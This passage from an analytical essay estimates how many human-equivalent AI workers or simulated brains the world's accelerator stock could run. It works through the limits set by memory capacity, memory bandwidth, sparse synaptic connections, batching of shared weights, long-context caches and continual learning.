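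For software, the objection has become weaker since Epoch AI made its estimate. imec tested models on coding tasks from the public benchmark SWE-Bench Pro. Kimi K3 solved 86.4% of them and Claude Opus 4.8 solved 62.5%, though imec warns that Kimi K3 may have seen some of the tasks in training. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* reports that the most advanced coding agents can work for hours without help, up from a few minutes. According to Quilici and colleagues, long sessions of this kind now make up most of the traffic on the servers that run AI models. In a survey of 1,106 employed Americans that Epoch AI published in August 2026, one in five said AI did work they had once handed to a coworker or contractor.

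Models still fall short on whole jobs. In November 2026, Kelly Hong of Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from the organisation's own work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that none met the standard the organisation expects of an employee. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest-ranked models on Epoch AI's capabilities index.

A brain figure avoids this problem only in principle, since the software it assumes doesn't exist yet. For work models already do, measured tokens are much better evidence than synapse counts. Using the same divisor for complete employees is riskier, because the parts of a job that models learn last may also take the most reasoning. A complete worker could then need well over 5×10^13 FLOP/s, even if models need less and less computation for every task they do today.

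## Memory, bandwidth and sparse connections

The division counts only arithmetic. A computer also has to store numbers and move them to the circuits that do the arithmetic, and too little memory or bandwidth leaves those circuits idle. Carlsmith's estimates assume enough memory and communication to use every FLOP/s, and he warns that they don't show which actual computers could do what a brain does.

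Brain simulations often run out of memory before processing speed becomes the limit. Eugene Izhikevich would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store the synapse strengths in one of his simulations. He didn't have that much memory, so his program recomputed the network's wiring at every time step. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) concludes that memory capacity and the links between chips now limit simulations of mammal brains more than processing speed does.

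### Counting brains by memory

An H100 has 80 GB of fast memory, so the 20 million H100-equivalents in the reference stock hold about 1.6×10^18 bytes. The true total is probably somewhat higher. Nvidia's H200, for example, does arithmetic at the same speed as an H100 but has 76% more memory.

If a program stores the strength of each of a brain's 10^14 synapses in one byte, the brain takes up 100 terabytes, or the memory of 1,250 H100s. The reference stock can then hold only 16,000 different brains, although it has enough computing power to run 20 million at 10^15 FLOP/s each.

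One byte per synapse is a round figure. Carlsmith collected estimates of the information in a synapse's strength that range from a quarter of a bit to about five bits. At a quarter of a bit, the stock could hold 500,000 brains. But a program may also have to record which neurons each synapse connects. Fiala's 2007 estimate allows 48 bits to identify the synapse, 36 bits for each of the two neurons and 8 bits for the synapse's state. That comes to 16 bytes per synapse, which reduces the number of brains to 1,000.

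Byrnes thinks counting synapses greatly exaggerates the memory an AI would need. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, he estimates how much a person has learned by comparing the brain with GPT-3. He guesses that GPT-3 would compress to about 100 GB, and that it holds 100 times as much information about grammar, celebrities, insects and so on as any person does. A person's knowledge of such things would then take about 1 GB. He assigns that knowledge to roughly a tenth of the cortex, so the whole cortex would hold about 10 GB, or 10^11 bits. Storing that much would mean learning 100 bits every second for 25 years, a rate he thought was, if anything, too high.

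This works out at a thousandth of a bit per synapse. Byrnes explains the low figure partly by repetition. The visual cortex has to learn to detect edges separately in each part of the visual field, whereas an image-recognition program can store one edge detector and apply it everywhere. Synapses also do calculations, so a fact that the brain uses in 1,000 different calculations might need 1,000 synapses.

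In 2024 Byrnes raised his limit tenfold after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who was said to have memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Byrnes thought the text alone might compress to about 3 GB, but Peek also memorised telephone books, which are harder to compress.

The table compares these figures with the 1.4 terabytes of parameters in Kimi K3, the model that imec tested on coding tasks.

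| What each separate copy stores | Bytes per copy | Copies the reference stock can hold |
|---|---|---|
| Synapse strengths and wiring | 1.6×10^15 | 1,000 |
| One byte per synapse | 10^14 | 16,000 |
| Kimi K3's parameters | 1.4×10^12 | 1.1 million |
| Byrnes's revised limit, 10^12 bits | 1.25×10^11 | 13 million |
| Byrnes's original limit, 10^11 bits | 1.25×10^10 | 130 million |

The main objection to Byrnes's figures is that a compact store of information can be slow to use. Jacob Cannell, who read a draft of the post, argued that compressing a brain's memory would greatly increase the computation needed to run the brain. A critic who replied to the published post gave an example from computer graphics. A small neural network can store a three-dimensional scene, but the program has to use every parameter to work out what is at a single point. A table or a branching index takes far more space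 but finds the point in a few steps. On this view, the brain has so many synapses because they reduce the computation it has to do.

Byrnes answered that the brain should in that case get far more thinking out of each FLOP than GPT-3 does, but his own comparison suggested the reverse. That comparison and his claim that GPT-3 knows 100 times as much as a person both rest on very rough guesses. He also came to accept that a brain needs more capacity than its useful knowledge takes up. While it learns, it may have to track a huge number of possible ideas about the world, nearly all of them false, until it has the evidence to pick out the few worth keeping.

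The objection seems right about the divisor, because chips have to hold a whole working program and not just the facts in it. But the program may not need to be as large as a brain. Kimi K3 solves most of the coding tasks in imec's test with a seventieth of the memory that the brain's synapses would take, though it can't do everything a person can.

### Counting brains by bandwidth

Chips also need to read memory fast enough to keep their arithmetic units busy. An H100 can do about 2×10^15 8-bit operations a second but can read at most 3.35×10^12 bytes in that time, so to run at full speed it must use each byte it reads about 600 times. This imbalance has grown. Ma and Patterson (2026) report in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* that Nvidia GPUs' 64-bit arithmetic speed rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose only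 17-fold. The brain largely avoids this problem because a synapse stores its strength where it acts on a signal.

The critic argued that a brain-like model would need to read about one byte for every operation. With 10^14 spikes arriving at synapses each second, it would have to read 10^14 bytes a second:

10^14 ÷ (3.35×10^12) ≈ 30 H100s per brain

The reference stock could then run about 670,000 brains. Dividing its FLOP/s by Byrnes's 10^14 gives 200 million, so bandwidth lowers the count 300-fold.

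The total bandwidth behind this figure is fairly reliable. Epoch AI multiplied the number of each type of chip shipped since 2022 by that chip's bandwidth and got 7×10^19 bytes a second, enough for 700,000 brains. The number of bytes each brain must read is far less certain. Carlsmith's range is 10^13 to 10^15 spikes through synapses per second. At one byte per spike, the low end gives 6.7 million brains and the high end gives 67,000.

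Chips may not reach their rated bandwidth either. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) tested language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, each serving one user at a time, and found that the H100 achieved only 27% of its peak bandwidth, while the L4, a much slower chip, achieved 81%. At 27%, the count falls from 670,000 brains to about 180,000, though larger models may come closer to peak bandwidth.

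The limits on memory and bandwidth also interact. Thirty H100s can read 10^14 bytes a second, enough to run one brain at human speed, but they hold only 2.4 terabytes, while a brain's synapses would take up 100 terabytes at one byte each. A group of 1,250 H100s has enough memory for all the synapses, and enough bandwidth to run the brain at 42 times human speed. The reference stock would therefore support 16,000 different minds, which together would do as much thinking as 670,000 people. Even this estimate assumes that signals pass between the chips in each group without delay, which would be hard to achieve at such speeds.

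Byrnes considers bandwidth a minor problem because he thinks there is little data to read. The gaming card in his example reads 10^12 bytes a second, so it could read 10 GB of knowledge 100 times a second. If each brain needed that much bandwidth, the reference stock could run 67 million brains. He doubts that a mind needs even that much. People often need a hint before a painting reminds them of a drawing they once saw, whereas a program that searched its whole memory many times a second would make the connection at once. He concludes that most of what a person knows is dormant at any moment.

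Byrnes's revised limit of 100 GB weakens the argument, because the card could read that much only ten times a second and its memory holds just 24 GB. He acknowledged that bandwidth might be a serious constraint but kept his 75% estimate that one gaming PC would be enough. He expected researchers to find ways around the problem.

### Sparse connections

Accelerators reach their rated speed when they multiply dense matrices, which are tables of numbers that are nearly all nonzero. A matrix can represent the connections between two groups of neurons, with a row for each neuron in one group and a column for each neuron in the other. If two neurons don't connect, their entry is zero, but the accelerator normally still multiplies by it.

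Most pairs of neurons in a brain have no connection. A single matrix for 10^11 neurons would have 10^22 entries, and with 10^14 synapses only one entry in 100 million would be anything but zero. A program can do much better by using separate matrices for groups of neighbouring neurons, which connect to one another more often. The critic estimated that even these local matrices would have at least ten entries for every real synapse in the cortex, and more in the cerebellum. A dense simulation would also process every entry at each time step, whether or not a spike had arrived:

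10^15 entries × 100 steps per second = 10^17 FLOP/s

A program that did one operation for each of 10^14 spikes a second would need 10^14 FLOP/s. The dense version does 1,000 times as much arithmetic for the same result, with a factor of ten from computing connections that don't exist and a factor of 100 from computing connections that are silent. Using the dense version reduces the count of human-equivalent workers on the reference stock from 200 million to 200,000.

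Skipping the zeros avoids the extra arithmetic but brings back the bandwidth problem. The program has to fetch a few weights from scattered places whenever a neuron fires, and it uses each of them only once. The dense version also has a bandwidth problem if it runs one brain at a time, because it must read 10^15 entries 100 times a second. At one byte per entry, the reference stock could run only 670 brains that way. Reaching the count of 200,000 requires running hundreds of copies with identical connections together, so that the chip can use each entry for all of them before reading the next.

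Carlsmith regards the computation wasted on zeros as an engineering problem rather than something a brain's tasks require, and some chip designers are trying to build hardware that skips the zeros. Byrnes's argument against simulating individual neurons also applies here. The cortex contains clusters of about 100 closely connected neurons, and a single piece of code might do the job of a whole cluster. Where the brain represents something by the activity of a scattered set of neurons, a program could represent it with a serial number.

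Language models already use a kind of sparsity that suits the chips. Models with fewer active parameters than total parameters usually divide part of each layer into blocks called experts, of which DeepSeek-V3 has 256. For each token, the chip skips most of the blocks and does ordinary dense arithmetic on the rest. Ma and Patterson point out that this makes much larger models affordable to train, but that running them takes more memory and more communication between chips.

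### Copies that share their weights

Workers that are copies of one trained model don't each need their own set of weights (the model's parameters). A chip can store one set and use it for many conversations.

This matters most when a model is generating text. It can process a whole prompt at once, using each parameter for many tokens, but it has to generate tokens one at a time because each depends on those before it. With a single user, the chips must read all the active parameters again for every new token.

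*Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI inference* works through an example of a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, all active and one byte each. The model needs at least 20 H100s to hold its parameters. For each token, those chips need about 0.05 milliseconds to do the arithmetic and 27 milliseconds to read the parameters, so they use about 0.2% of their arithmetic capacity. If they serve 100 users at once, they read each parameter once and apply it to all 100 conversations. Utilisation rises to about 20%, and each user still gets roughly 37 tokens a second.

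The reference stock could run 1 million sessions of this model if it served users one at a time, or 100 million if it served them in batches of 100. The real numbers would be lower, because the calculation leaves no memory for the conversations themselves and ignores delays between chips. But large batches are normal. The chip analysts SemiAnalysis reported in 2023 that OpenAI often handled more than 4,000 requests at once on a cluster of 128 GPUs.

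Small operators benefit less from batching. According to *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026), running a frontier model requires several GPUs for their memory alone, even for one user, and most of the arithmetic units then sit idle as the model writes. A count based on batching is therefore better suited to chips in a large company's data centre than to the same chips spread among thousands of owners.

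Copies of a simulated brain would gain less from sharing. They could use one stored set of synapses, which would remove the limit of 16,000, but their neurons would fire at different moments. If each synapse receives one spike a second and the program works in millisecond steps, 1,000 copies would together average only one spike per step at a given synapse. Reading each weight once for all the copies would therefore save much bandwidth only in groups of many thousands. For smaller groups, the count would stay near 670,000.

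**Long working contexts.** Each session of a language model also needs its own cache of intermediate results, which grows with the length of the text. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) finds that for long contexts, this cache can take up as much memory as the model's weights, or more. The chips must read it again for every token, and batching doesn't let sessions share that read, since each has a different cache.

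If each worker's cache takes up 10 GB, the reference stock has enough memory for at most 160 million workers, even with no room set aside for weights. At 10 tokens a second, each worker would read 10^11 bytes of cache a second, and the stock has enough bandwidth for 670 million workers, so memory would run out first. With 100 GB caches, the memory limit falls to 16 million workers, fewer than the 20 million that the FLOP/s division gives at 10^15 FLOP/s each. Agents that work for hours and keep everything they have read in the cache could plausibly need caches of that size.

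**Copies that keep learning.** Today's models generally keep their weights fixed while they work. Byrnes thinks a real AGI will have to keep updating them, as a brain does. If every copy of the 1.6-trillion-parameter model learned separately, each would need its own 20 H100s. The chips could no longer batch work from different copies, so the 100 million sessions would fall back to 1 million.

Copies might not have to diverge so much. One participant in the discussion of *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* expected millions of them to exchange small weight updates and stay nearly identical, with some loss of efficiency. A copy might also store only its differences from a shared model. If those differences were 1% of the size of the weights, or 16 GB, the reference stock would have room for about 100 million copies. Copies that had to learn private information about different employers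 would be harder to keep nearly identical than copies that were all learning the same trade.

New kinds of memory may help models with fixed weights more than models that keep learning. Ma and Patterson propose stacks of flash memory with about ten times the capacity of the memory now placed beside the processor and similar read speed. Flash wears out with frequent rewriting, so they recommend it for weights that don't change during use. An AI worker that updated its weights all day would still need the scarcer memory now beside the processor.
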